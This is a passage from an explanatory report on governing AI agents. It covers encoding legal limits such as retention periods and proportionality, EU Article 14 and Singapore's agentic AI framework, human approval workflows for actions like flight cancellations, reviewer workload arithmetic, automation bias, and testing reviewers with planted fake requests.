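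The company can choose a storage period, say two years, and encode it. The program then enforces the company's interpretation of the law, which a regulator or court may reject. The right period can also change without any change to the rule, for example when the system is put to a new use or a new risk is discovered. Privacy law may also favour shorter storage, so someone has to weigh privacy against the reasons for longer storage.

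"Proportionate" is harder still, because it compares a measure with a risk. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. One recruiter's approval may be enough when the agent rejects ten applicants a day. If it rejects 2,000, the same recruiter has about 14 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, and the approval rule still passes every email. The company should record why it chose each limit and when it will review that choice, so that it can show a regulator more than a list of verdicts.

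### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework, developed by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends technical and organisational measures, including telling users what an agent can do, what data it can access and what the users are responsible for. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* adds that organisations should consider training employees to oversee agents effectively.

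Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. A company in Singapore could therefore follow the framework, enforce all its own rules and still be liable for a harmful action. Its decision log might help establish what happened, but showing that the agent obeyed the company's rules wouldn't settle who should pay.

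### Human approval as a verdict

When a policy engine refers an action to a person, that person needs to know exactly what approving it will do and why the engine referred it. For a cancellation, the details include the passenger, the flight, the refund, and whether the cancellation can be undone. The approval should cover only those details. If the refund falls from $300 to $0 while the request is waiting, the harness should ask again. If nobody answers in time, the harness should treat that as a refusal.

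The right person to ask depends on what needs approval. A customer can confirm that they want to cancel, but they need a manager to waive the company's $500 limit, and the manager can't consent for them. Some actions need both the customer's consent and the manager's waiver, and the harness should record them separately.

Having people review every action is rarely practical. In his interview with Computertrends, Bice gave the example of an airline with 100,000 booking changes a day. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took about 33 seconds to judge an action on the most effective screen. At that speed, reviewing every change would take about 920 hours a day, or 115 people working eight-hour shifts. If the rules settled 99% of the changes automatically, reviewing the remaining 1,000 would take about nine hours.

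Many large US companies already let AI systems act without real-time human involvement. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy EY of senior AI executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Among those whose companies use AI agents, 85% said some of their systems do this. The figure doesn't show whether the actions are low-risk, such as looking up a flight's status, or high-risk, such as making large payments.

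Regulators treat careless approval as a risk. Article 14 requires overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that Singapore's updated framework of May 2026 also addresses it. But there is little direct evidence on how quickly people start to approve agents' requests out of habit, and the study by Hossain and colleagues was too short to measure this.

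A company can test how carefully its reviewers check requests by occasionally adding a fake one that they should refuse, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. The harness must prevent a fake request from running even if the reviewer approves it. If reviewers approve many of the fakes, or approve nearly everything within two seconds, their approval adds little protection. The company could then send them fewer requests by having the rules allow the routine ones and refuse those that reviewers should never approve.
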